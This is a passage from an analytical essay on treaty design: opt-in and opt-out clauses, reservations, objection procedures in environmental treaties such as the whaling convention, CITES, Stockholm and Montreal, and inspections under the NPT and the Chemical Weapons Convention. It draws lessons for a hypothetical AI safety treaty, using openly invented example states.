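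Galbraith's explanation comes from behavioural economics. People tend to keep whatever they start with, even when an alternative would suit them slightly better. Studies have found this repeatedly in individuals, and individuals ultimately make treaty decisions. In a foreign ministry, it would mean that nobody proposes a change on a matter as remote as a possible court case. If the same 100 states faced both kinds of clause and responded at Galbraith's average rates, 20 would refuse the court's jurisdiction and five would accept it whatever the default, while the other 75 would follow the default.

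Seventy-five is an upper limit, because the states and treaties behind the averages were not the same. Negotiators tend to choose opt-in clauses for obligations that states dislike. Since 1985 most environmental treaties in Vermeer and Akande's sample have had an opt-in clause on disputes, and none has gone further. Governments are reluctant because environmental damage is often spread across many countries, the evidence is technical, and they prefer regular reports and review by other parties to a lawsuit. Perhaps few of them would have accepted the court even under an opt-out clause, but no environmental treaty in the sample has one, so there is no direct comparison.

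Most of the treaties that provide for jurisdiction and do not mention reservations date from the 1940s and 1950s, while express opt-outs became common by the 1960s. Part of the fall from 95% to 80% may therefore be due to growing hostility to the court rather than the wording.

The states that join also differ. A government that strongly objects to the court may stay out of a treaty that makes jurisdiction compulsory but join one that makes it optional. The parties to the stricter treaty will then look more willing to accept jurisdiction, even though the clause did not change any government's position. Acceptance rates do not show this effect because they count only the states that joined.

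Another reason for the low opt-in figure, unrelated to bias, is that a state that has already made a declaration under the optional clause gains little by opting in to the court's jurisdiction again under a particular treaty. Western European governments, most of which have made declarations, may have left these clauses unused because they were redundant. This cannot explain why four-fifths of parties leave the court's jurisdiction in place when a treaty supplies it by default, since only about two-fifths of states accept it in general.

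It is also unclear whose bias would affect the choice. Van Aaken notes that officials may be biased themselves or may expect their voters and legislators to be. *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, reports experiments in which patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many members. This suggests that individual psychology affects treaty choices, but it does not show that officials follow defaults.

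Broude (2015), in *International Law as Behavior Symposium*, complicates the behavioural account by looking at the people who write the defaults. Trade agreements on services use either a "positive list", under which a state opens only the sectors it names, or a "negative list", under which it opens everything except what it names. Either method can produce any outcome. Yet in talks on a new services agreement, negotiators often spent more time on the listing method than on the sectors. They expected a positive list to stay short. In the end they combined the two methods. A rule against discriminating between foreign and domestic firms would cover every sector unless a state made an exception, and market access would cover only the sectors a state listed.

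Practical burdens explain some of this, since the United States already had a negative list from the North American Free Trade Agreement and the EU would have had to produce one. But the episode suggests that negotiators know defaults matter and bargain over them, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of a default from the preferences that produced it. The European Commission and the United States likewise disputed the default for private companies in the Framework Convention.

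On balance, the evidence supports the view that defaults affect how many states accept a clause, because the gap is so large and because the same kind of complaint procedure attracts very different numbers of states depending on whether it is opt-in or opt-out. The size of the effect for any particular obligation is uncertain. Defaults should have most influence on governments with no strong view and least on those with a settled policy, such as China and the United States. China's foreign ministry has said that China excludes compulsory dispute settlement "without exception" when it joins multilateral conventions. The United States has opted out almost every time since the *Nicaragua* case.

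Van Aaken proposes applying the same insight to reservations. A treaty could count silence as an objection rather than as acceptance, or invalidate any reservation to which, say, 10% of the parties object. A 10% rule would lower the threshold in the racial discrimination convention from 122 objections to 19. States wary of scrutiny would probably resist such a rule, for the reasons Broude describes.

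### Do options bring in more parties?

The usual argument for an optional clause is that more states will join a treaty if they can leave out the part they dislike. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares such devices to insurance policies. A government unsure how a treaty will turn out is more willing to join, and may agree to more demanding terms, if it can adjust or end its commitments. The option can also let a state change its obligations openly instead of breaking them.

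Helfer warns that options that are too easy to use encourage governments to drop obligations whenever they become inconvenient. Other parties then have less reason to invest in compliance, because they expect their partners to leave. Options that are too hard to use may prevent agreement or lead to widespread violations. Negotiators who want a demanding treaty can also limit it to a smaller group of like-minded states. Two European environmental treaties, on the Rhine and the north-east Atlantic, provide for compulsory arbitration. None of the worldwide environmental treaties in Vermeer and Akande's sample does so without an opt-in.

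That contrast suggests a trade-off between participation and depth. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that governments comply with most treaties because most require little of them. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. On this view, a long list of parties with good compliance records is weak evidence that a treaty has changed anything.

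Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Under that assumption, admitting a reluctant state lowers the common standard. If members may commit to different levels, a reluctant state can join at a low level without reducing what the others have promised. Optional clauses allow this, which is the best theoretical argument for them. They help less where the enthusiastic states' obligations are only worthwhile if their rivals share them. For example, a government may refuse to restrain its own AI developers while a rival state uses an opt-out to leave its developers unrestrained.

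Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Precise obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Treaties with provisions on assistance and dispute settlement attracted more parties. They conclude that negotiators need not always dilute a treaty to attract members. However, many dispute settlement clauses in environmental treaties are opt-in, so a state can join without accepting them. The finding on dispute settlement may therefore be weak evidence of how states would respond to compulsory jurisdiction.

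There is better evidence on how many parties accept an option than on how many extra parties it attracts. Article 124 of the Rome Statute, a typical case, may have helped to secure France's early ratification, but it did not persuade the United States, which had much broader objections and has never ratified.

### A worked illustration

The numbers below are invented, except for the acceptance rates, which are Galbraith's averages. Suppose 40 states would ratify a treaty with a compulsory rule on testing frontier models, and 60 would ratify if the rule were optional.

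- With the compulsory rule, the treaty binds all 40 parties to test.
- With an opt-out clause and 80% acceptance, it binds 48 of the 60.
- With an opt-in clause and 5% acceptance, it binds 3 of the 60.

If the estimate of 20 extra parties is right, the opt-out clause is worth including because it binds eight more states. It would need 50 parties to match the 40 states bound without it, since 80% of 50 is 40. At 5% acceptance, the opt-in clause could never bind 40 states, because that would take 800 parties and the United Nations has 193 members.

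Counting states gives a state with no AI industry the same weight as one that hosts the leading developers. To correct for this, suppose that two invented states, Halvia and Tormark, have 60% and 25% of the world's frontier development, and fifteen smaller developer states have 1% each. Tormark never accepts the rule. Ten of the smaller developer states ratify the compulsory treaty, and twelve accept under the opt-out clause. Three states accept under the opt-in clause, all of them smaller developers unless Halvia replaces one. If Halvia accepts under the compulsory treaty or the opt-out clause, it replaces a state with no frontier development, so the number of accepting states does not change.

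| Rule | States that accept | Share of frontier development if Halvia refuses | Share if Halvia accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 40 | 10% | 70% |
| Opt-out | 48 | 12% | 72% |
| Opt-in | 3 | 3% | 62% |

Three states including Halvia account for 62% of frontier development, while 48 states without it account for 12%. Moving from a compulsory rule to an opt-out clause adds two percentage points, and Halvia's participation adds 60. These shares are based on where developers are located, not where they sell their models.

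The 80% average is a poor guide to Halvia's decision. It includes many states that were unlikely to come before the court and had no reason to send a letter. A government whose companies lead the field would study a clause on testing closely and would probably settle its view before signing. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are among the governments that most consistently opt out of the court's jurisdiction. Their objection to an international court does not prove that they would reject a testing rule, but it shows that being bound by default has not been enough to keep them from opting out.

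Under a clause modelled on Article 124, Halvia could ratify on condition that its developers were exempt for seven years. The treaty would then cover 12% of frontier development during the exemption and 72% afterwards, provided Halvia did not withdraw first. Much of the benefit would depend on how short an exemption the other parties could negotiate, because seven years is a long time in AI.

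## Objections to new rules in environmental treaties

Treaties on technical subjects need new rules as science and industry change, and a state can limit its obligations by objecting to a rule adopted after it joined. AI treaties will face this problem if they contain thresholds, such as the amount of training computation above which a model must be tested. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the parties would have to revise such a threshold often. Environmental treaties have several procedures for revising their rules, and some of these procedures have reached private companies much better than others.

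### How a party escapes a new rule

Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Waiting for 180 governments to ratify each change would take years. Environmental treaties therefore usually put technical details in an annex that the parties can amend by vote, and most let an outvoted party opt out of the new rule.

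The whaling convention of 1946 has one of the earliest procedures of this kind. Its annex, called the Schedule, sets seasons, protected species and catch limits. The International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote, can amend the Schedule by three-quarters of the votes cast. Under Article V (International Environmental Agreements Database, *International Convention For The Regulation Of Whaling*), governments have 90 days to object after the Commission notifies them of a change. The change does not apply to a government that objects unless it later withdraws its objection.

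A single objection postpones the rule for everyone by at least another 90 days, so that other governments can reconsider. The delay is fair to a government that accepted a limit because it expected its competitors to do the same. But it gives those competitors a reason and an opportunity to object as well.

The procedure was in use by 1949, when France alone objected to an amendment on whaling off Madagascar, French West Africa and other coasts, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database. An objection can be as selective as a reservation. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) records that Japan objected to the Southern Ocean whale sanctuary of 1994 only as it applies to Antarctic minke whales.

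### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru withdrew its objection the next year. Iceland's parliament decided by one vote not to object.

Japan gave up its objection to the ban on commercial whaling under pressure from outside the treaty. An American law, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, required the US government to cut the fishing rights of any country it certified as undermining the International Whaling Commission. Japan's fish catch in American waters was far larger than its total whale catch. In 1984 the two governments agreed that Japan would end commercial whaling by 1988 and that Washington would not certify it. Conservation groups sued to force certification, but the US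 Supreme Court upheld the deal in 1986, and Japan then withdrew its objection in stages.

The convention had another way out. Under Article VIII a government may permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research, on whatever conditions it thinks fit, and such whaling is exempt from the whole convention. The International Whaling Commission lists catches since the moratorium by country and legal basis, which gives these totals up to 2009:

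| Country | Legal basis | Period | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Objection | 1985–1987 | 6,056 |
| Japan | Objection | 1985–1987 | 5,519 |
| Japan | Research permits | 1987–2009 | 12,726 |
| Norway | Objection | 1986–1987 | 752 |
| Norway | Objection | 1993–2009 | 8,353 |
| Iceland | Reservation | 2006–2009 | 258 |

Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic the season after its last commercial season there. Over the next two decades, it killed more than twice as many whales under research permits as it had under its objection. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's then-current Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan started a new programme and, in 2015, excluded disputes about marine living resources from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Governments could use a research exemption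 in an AI treaty the same way if each could decide for itself what counts as research.

Iceland, which had not objected in time, left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. The Commission had twice refused to recognise the reservation before it accepted Iceland's return by 19 votes to 18, with Iceland itself voting. Many members objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. A deadline for objections therefore gives limited protection if a state that missed it can leave and rejoin with a reservation.

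Japan could not revive the objection it had withdrawn. In September 2018 the Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and that December Japan gave notice that it would leave. Under Article XI, notice given by 1 January takes effect on 30 June, and Japanese companies resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019. By leaving, Japan also gave up the treaty right on which its Antarctic research whaling depended, and it now hunts only in its own waters.

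The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986 through these routes, but also credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. Both points are fair. Most whaling countries stopped, and Norway's catch has stayed well below the group's figure of about 2,000 minke whales a year before the moratorium. Without the right to object, Norway might have left the convention or never joined it. But the right was most valuable to the few countries with a whaling industry to protect, and those were also the countries whose compliance mattered most.

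Some whaling companies avoided the rules without any government filing an objection. The convention applies to ships and land stations under its members' jurisdiction, so a company could escape it by registering its ship in a non-member state. During the 1970s the whaler *Sierra* flew a series of flags, including those of Somalia and Cyprus, and sold its meat to Japan. Members responded by restricting trade with non-members, and Japan banned imports of whale products from them in 1979. Chile, Peru, South Korea and Spain joined the convention around then. The ban worked because the ships could change flags easily but had only one large market. Market access is also relevant to AI developers that might move to states outside a treaty.

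### Reservations to listed species

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES, 1973) regulates cross-border trade in the species it lists. Appendix I bans commercial trade, and Appendix II allows trade under permits. The parties can add a species by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and the listing takes effect 90 days after the meeting. During those 90 days, any party may make a reservation to the listing. A state may also make reservations on particular species when it joins, but may not make general reservations.

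CITES treats a party with a reservation on a species as a non-party for trade in that species. This limits what the party can gain, because it still needs a trading partner that the listing does not bind. Norway, Iceland and Japan have reservations to the Appendix I listings of certain whales, so Norwegian companies can sell minke meat to Japan but not to Germany, which has no such reservation and must refuse the import. The Animal Welfare Institute, an American campaign group, reported that Norwegian whalers exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products under the reservation in 15 years, a small amount for an industry that killed hundreds of whales a year.

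Since 1983, the parties have also recommended that a government with a reservation to an Appendix I listing treat the species as if it were in Appendix II, and so still require permits. The recommendation is not binding, but it gives a reserving government an option between the full ban and no control.

### Accepting each chemical separately

The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (2001) restricts chemicals that last for years in the environment and build up in living things. It began with twelve, including DDT, and the parties have added many more. A new listing takes effect after one year for all parties except those that have notified the UN that they cannot accept it. But Article 25(4) lets a state declare, when it joins, that a new listing will bind it only if it ratifies that listing.

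The United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* register lists 186 parties, and 18 of them, including China, India, Russia, Canada, Australia and South Korea, have such a declaration. The convention's first nine additions took effect for most parties in August 2010. Canada accepted them in January 2011 and China in December 2013. Russia accepted four of the nine in 2016, India accepted five in 2020, and Bangladesh accepted the additions in 2022.

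Australia has accepted none of the additions in the register. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Stockholm Convention* page, parliament must ratify each chemical separately. The department limits the country's treaty duties on waste to the original twelve pollutants. Australian companies may still face national rules on the newer ones. In July 2025, for example, Australia banned three of the "forever chemicals" on the Stockholm list. But it has no treaty duties on those chemicals, so it could repeal the ban without breaching the treaty.

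Both defaults operate in the same treaty, so they allow a closer comparison than the court clauses that Galbraith studied. In 2023 the parties listed UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. Of the 168 parties that new listings bind by default, six gave notice that they could not accept this one: Singapore, the United Kingdom, Thailand, the EU, Norway and Ethiopia. The total is 32 if the EU's notice also counts for the member states in this group. The register shows no acceptance from the 18 parties with declarations under which new listings bind them only if they accept. The groups chose their own defaults, so the gap does not measure the effect of inertia alone. Some of the 18 also have long parliamentary procedures, which would explain a delay even if they do not oppose the rule.

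Opt-outs under the standard procedure are often temporary. The EU opted out of the listing of a flame retardant in 2014 because its own legislation was not ready, and it withdrew its notice in 2016. New Zealand stayed out of the nine additions for six years. A state that opts out must say so publicly, whereas one with an Article 25(4) declaration can leave a new chemical unregulated without explanation.

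Companies also get relief through exemptions for particular uses, which the parties write into a chemical's listing. The South African government, for example, has told its industry which exemptions were open for application under recent listings. Exemptions are more transparent than a government's refusal to accept a listing, because the other parties have agreed to the use.

### Binding every party in the Montreal Protocol

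The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. It takes a stricter approach by forbidding reservations (Article 18), so no government could join while exempting its own chemical industry. It has 198 parties, including every UN member state.

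Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already controls. They must first seek consensus. If they can't reach it, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. This "adjustment" binds all parties six months after notification, even those that voted against it. Until an amendment agreed in 1990 changed the rule, the majority instead had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat text.

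The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the late 1990s. The parties agreed in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the 1992 adjustments were binding on all parties. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may still have helped them agree, because a government that knew it could be outvoted had a reason to settle.

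Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. More than 160 have ratified the Kigali Amendment of 2016 on hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming gases that replaced many CFCs. The protocol also limits trade with countries that stay out of an amendment, which makes staying out less attractive.

Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. They also had to ban imports of listed products containing CFCs, so a non-party could lose export markets for its refrigerators as well as its CFCs. Article 4(9) treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical. The trade ban for hydrofluorocarbons starts in 2033. A non-party may still trade if it proves that it complies with the controls,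 so a state does not lose this trade merely by failing to ratify.

The way consumption is counted reinforces the ban. A party's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 exports to non-parties have not been subtracted. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of a controlled chemical, imports 10 and exports 30, including 20 to a non-party. Only the 10 tonnes exported to parties are subtracted, so its consumption is 100 tonnes instead of 80. If another country's law allowed a sale to a non-party, the sale would use up the allowance of the exporter's own government.

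Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting substances ten extra years to comply with the main controls. Since 1991, a Multilateral Fund financed by richer parties has approved more than $4 billion to help them convert factories and train technicians. Under Article 5(5), their capacity to comply depends on this finance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after governments had agreed to create the fund. Both had large plans for refrigeration, so their absence would have undermined the treaty.

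### How the ozone rules reached chemical companies

The protocol's limits apply to states, which turned them into limits on companies. The United States, for example, gave each of its five CFC producers an allowance based on its 1986 output and reduced the allowances as the protocol's limits fell. Article 4B later required every party to license imports and exports. By the four-link test, the protocol reached CFC manufacturers almost everywhere, because their states were parties, could not have excluded private industry from the limits, had only the exemptions that the parties had agreed, and had quotas or bans in domestic law.

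The exemptions also differ from those in the whaling convention. The parties decide together which uses of a banned chemical are essential, so a government cannot exempt its companies on its own. The parties allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban. Farmers who used the pesticide methyl bromide had to persuade their government to request an exemption, which the other parties then had to approve.

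The treaty's design only partly explains its success. In the mid-1980s the world made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of it, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the total. Governments could therefore regulate the producers without inspecting millions of refrigerators. The protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, but the ratifying states had to account for two-thirds of world consumption.

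Substitutes for CFCs were also affordable. Makers of spray cans could switch to cheaper propellants, and many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or stop cleaning them. Replacements for refrigeration cost more, but CFC producers were among the companies best placed to sell them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the firm announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The US government estimated that the protocol's benefits to Americans were more than a hundred times its cost, so the United States had good reason to act even if few other countries did.

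These causes are hard to separate. Trade limits probably mattered most to countries that exported refrigerators and electronics, finance to China and India, and substitutes to the companies. The parties have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is expected to recover by around the middle of the century (United Nations handbook, 2018). Domestic enforcement still mattered late in the phase-out. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising although no country reported making it, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

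### The limits of a ban on reservations

Like the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) forbids reservations (Article 27). Its parties nonetheless have very different obligations, because each chooses its own target. Article 4(2) requires a party to prepare and maintain successive national contributions "that it intends to achieve" and to pursue domestic measures towards them, but does not require it to reach its target.

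A government that wants to spare its coal or steel companies therefore does not need a reservation. It can set a target that requires little of them, or miss a more ambitious one. Under the agreement, each new target is supposed to go beyond the last, and other governments and campaigners can criticise weak targets because they are published, but the parties cannot vote to impose a stricter one. Membership became universal, which is consistent with the trade-off between participation and depth.

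The Framework Convention permits only one reservation and similarly leaves each party to choose how it deals with private companies. Both treaties restrict reservations so that all parties accept the same text, but that text allows parties to make different commitments.

Leaving the Paris Agreement is also easier than leaving many older treaties. The United States gave notice in January 2025, and its exit took effect a year later. A longer notice period might not have put states off joining. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, found that states were more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods, though few treaties have them.

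### What AI thresholds would inherit

Suppose an AI treaty requires safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its parties vote to lower the figure to 10²⁵. Halvia, the invented state with 60% of the world's frontier development, votes against the change. Whether the lower figure binds Halvia depends on which procedure the drafters copied from environmental treaties.

| Procedure | When the lower figure takes effect | How Halvia escapes | A government that does nothing |
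|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | After 90 days, or at least 180 if anyone objects | Objects in time | Bound |
| CITES | After 90 days | Makes a reservation in time | Bound |
| Stockholm, standard | After one year | Gives notice within the year | Bound |
| Stockholm, Article 25(4) | 90 days after each state accepts it | Does nothing | Not bound |
| Montreal adjustment | After six months | Leaves the treaty | Bound |

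Under the whaling procedure, Halvia's objection would exempt most of the world's frontier models from the lower threshold. Other states with developers would then have an extra 90 days to object, and a commercial reason to do so. The CITES procedure would exempt the same models. It would treat Halvia as a non-party for the new threshold, but that would disadvantage Halvia only if the treaty restricted trade with non-parties, which the safety rules of an AI treaty need not do.

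The Stockholm option would work worst for AI. A government that took as long as India did to accept the chemicals added in 2009 would be ratifying a threshold that developers had passed many years earlier. Parties would also be bound by different thresholds, so a company would have to check which governments had joined and which revision each had accepted.

Only the Montreal procedure would bind Halvia against its vote, and Halvia would know that before joining. It would probably ask for votes weighted by industry size, as the original protocol weighted them by consumption. If a majority had to represent at least half of frontier development, Halvia could veto every adjustment, because the other states together have only 40%. With one vote per state, it might stay out. The Montreal negotiators had an easier task because the United States, the largest producer, wanted strict rules.

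Even this procedure is slow by the standards of AI. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that votes on it, and the decision takes effect six months after notification, so the process takes at least a year. The EU's AI Act has a faster method for changing its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can change the figure unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a few months. An objection from either blocks the change for everyone instead of exempting the objector, so companies in all member states face the same threshold.

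The distinction between adjustments and amendments would matter too. Lowering a compute threshold resembles tightening the limit on a controlled chemical. Adding a capability threshold, such as a rule for any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help, is more like adding a new chemical, which each party would have to ratify under the Montreal model. Drafters could avoid this by including both kinds of threshold in the original treaty and letting the parties adjust them later.

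Capability thresholds also lack the clear units that helped the ozone treaty. Governments can report tonnes of CFCs and developers can count training operations, but a model's measured capability depends on which tests evaluators use and how much effort they put into them. A government that disliked a capability threshold might never need to object, because it could accept the threshold and let its developers choose a test on which their models were unlikely to reach it.

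## Optional inspections and private industry in arms control

If a treaty required tests of AI models, governments would have to take each other's word for the results unless somebody could inspect the developers. In decades of arms control negotiations, states have often accepted a ban on a weapon more readily than the inspections needed to check it, so several agreements let them accept the two separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to accept both. It is the closest precedent for a treaty on frontier developers because it sends international inspectors into private factories.

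### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in the country, so private power companies must account for their fuel just as state-owned ones do.

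Inspectors under this agreement mostly visit sites that the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that each state may conclude or decline. It expands inspectors' access to information and sites so that they can also look for undeclared activities (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021). A state with the protocol must report on uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and some research that uses no nuclear material.

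The protocol requires less of governments when research is private. A state must declare nuclear fuel research that it funds, authorises or controls. For other research, it must only "make every reasonable effort" to supply information, and only when the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or some waste treatment. The Framework Convention's separate rules for public and private actors follow a similar pattern.

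At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only a safeguards agreement. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had neither, although South Sudan is not required to have a safeguards agreement because it has not joined the NPT.

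The states without an Additional Protocol in force included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Iran signed in 2003, never ratified, and ended its voluntary application of the protocol in 2021. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards because it regards the protocol as voluntary. Brazil has also guarded its enrichment technology closely, and in 2004 it limited what inspectors could see of the centrifuges at its Resende plant.

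An acceptance rate of 73% is high for an opt-in commitment. Galbraith found an average of 5% for opt-in clauses on the International Court of Justice. Outside pressure explains much of the difference. The IAEA and many governments have campaigned for the protocol, and some suppliers, such as Australia, make it a condition of selling uranium, so a state that wants nuclear fuel has a commercial reason to accept inspections.

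States with very little nuclear material can also reduce inspections by adopting a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the ordinary safeguards procedures. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. The IAEA reports that 15 states still had the old version after 2024, and that it no longer draws safeguards conclusions for them. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024.

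The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections. In the 1960s Japan, West Germany and other industrial states objected that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets, while American and British competitors escaped both. The United States and the United Kingdom responded in 1967 by offering to open civilian plants to inspection. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made "voluntary offer" agreements, which let each state choose which of its facilities the IAEA may inspect and remove facilities from the list. The IAEA inspects only a few of the listed facilities.

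All five also have Additional Protocols, but each chose its own terms. U.S. federal law requires the president, before changing the list of sites the country declares under its protocol, to send Congress the proposed additions and removals and certify that the security agencies have examined each site. It also bars the IAEA from sampling air, water or soil across a wide area of the country unless the president has made specified findings and reported them to Congress.

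These offers helped to answer the complaint about unfair competition, but inspectors learn little from them about the five states' weapons programmes, because each state leaves its military sites off the list. If an AI treaty copied this approach, the United States and China could choose which of their laboratories inspectors might visit, and they could most easily cite security to leave out the laboratories with the most capable models.

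### Choosing protocols on conventional weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gives states more choice. Almost all of its restrictions on weapons are in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them to join. Takó (2023), in *Clauses Providing Possibility of Choice in International Treaties*, notes that the UN Secretary-General put off accepting a state's accession until the state had specified which protocols it would be bound by.

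The convention's first three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The parties added protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and explosive remnants of war in 2003. Requiring states to accept two protocols does not guarantee much, because few armies had any use for undetectable fragments. A state could accept that ban and one other protocol and remain free to use the other weapons. The United States joined in 1995 with the protocols on fragments and landmines, and accepted the other three only in 2009.

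The original landmine protocol did not apply to civil wars, where armies and rebels laid many of the mines that killed civilians. In 1996 the parties extended it to those wars. They also required all anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and those laid outside fenced and monitored areas to self-destruct. They did not ban the mines, because the conference worked by consensus and several military powers wanted to keep them. Canada and other dissatisfied governments then negotiated a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines and permits no reservations.

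More than 160 states joined the Ottawa Convention, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. All five have accepted the 1996 protocol, so the optional approach placed some limits on major military powers that rejected a ban. The ban changed the conduct of many more states, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia. Neither treaty provides for routine inspections of the companies that make mines.

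### Private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been in force since April 1997. Its inspection body is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention has 193 parties. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The negotiators could not simply ban the ingredients of chemical weapons, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics. The treaty therefore had to cover civilian factories, most of which are private.

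Article XXII prevents governments from leaving those factories out. It forbids reservations to the convention's articles and permits reservations to the annexes only if they are compatible with the convention's object and purpose (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII*). The annexes contain the lists of chemicals and the detailed inspection rules, so a state could in theory seek changes there. But the basic duties on private companies are in Articles VI and VII, which every party accepts.

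The US Senate disliked this restriction. It approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 with 28 conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. In the first condition, the Senate asserts its constitutional right to attach reservations "notwithstanding Article XXII" (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). It did not use this right, according to the Arms Control Association. In another condition, the Senate says American negotiators should not agree to treaties that ban reservations.

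Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids states to do (OPCW's *Article VII*). A party must also apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a chemist from Kestria, the invented state in earlier examples, makes nerve gas in another country, Kestria's criminal law must cover the act. If a foreign subsidiary of a Kestrian company makes it, the convention relies on the country where the subsidiary operates to outlaw the act.

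Compliance with Article VII is still incomplete. By July 2025, 166 parties had reported implementing laws, but only 130 of those laws covered all the initial measures the convention requires (OPCW, 2025). The other 27 parties had no law or had not reported one. Twenty-eight years after the convention took effect, about a third of the parties had not shown that the fourth link of the four-link test was complete.

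Article VI makes companies' activities visible to the other parties. Each party must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities within 30 days of joining, update the declaration every year, and give inspectors access (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). In return, inspectors must avoid undue intrusion and protect confidential information. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the number of industry inspections in 2025:

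| Category | What it covers | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some legitimate uses, not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with major legitimate uses, made in large quantities | Phosgene | 10 |
| Other plants | Plants making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary factories | 130 |

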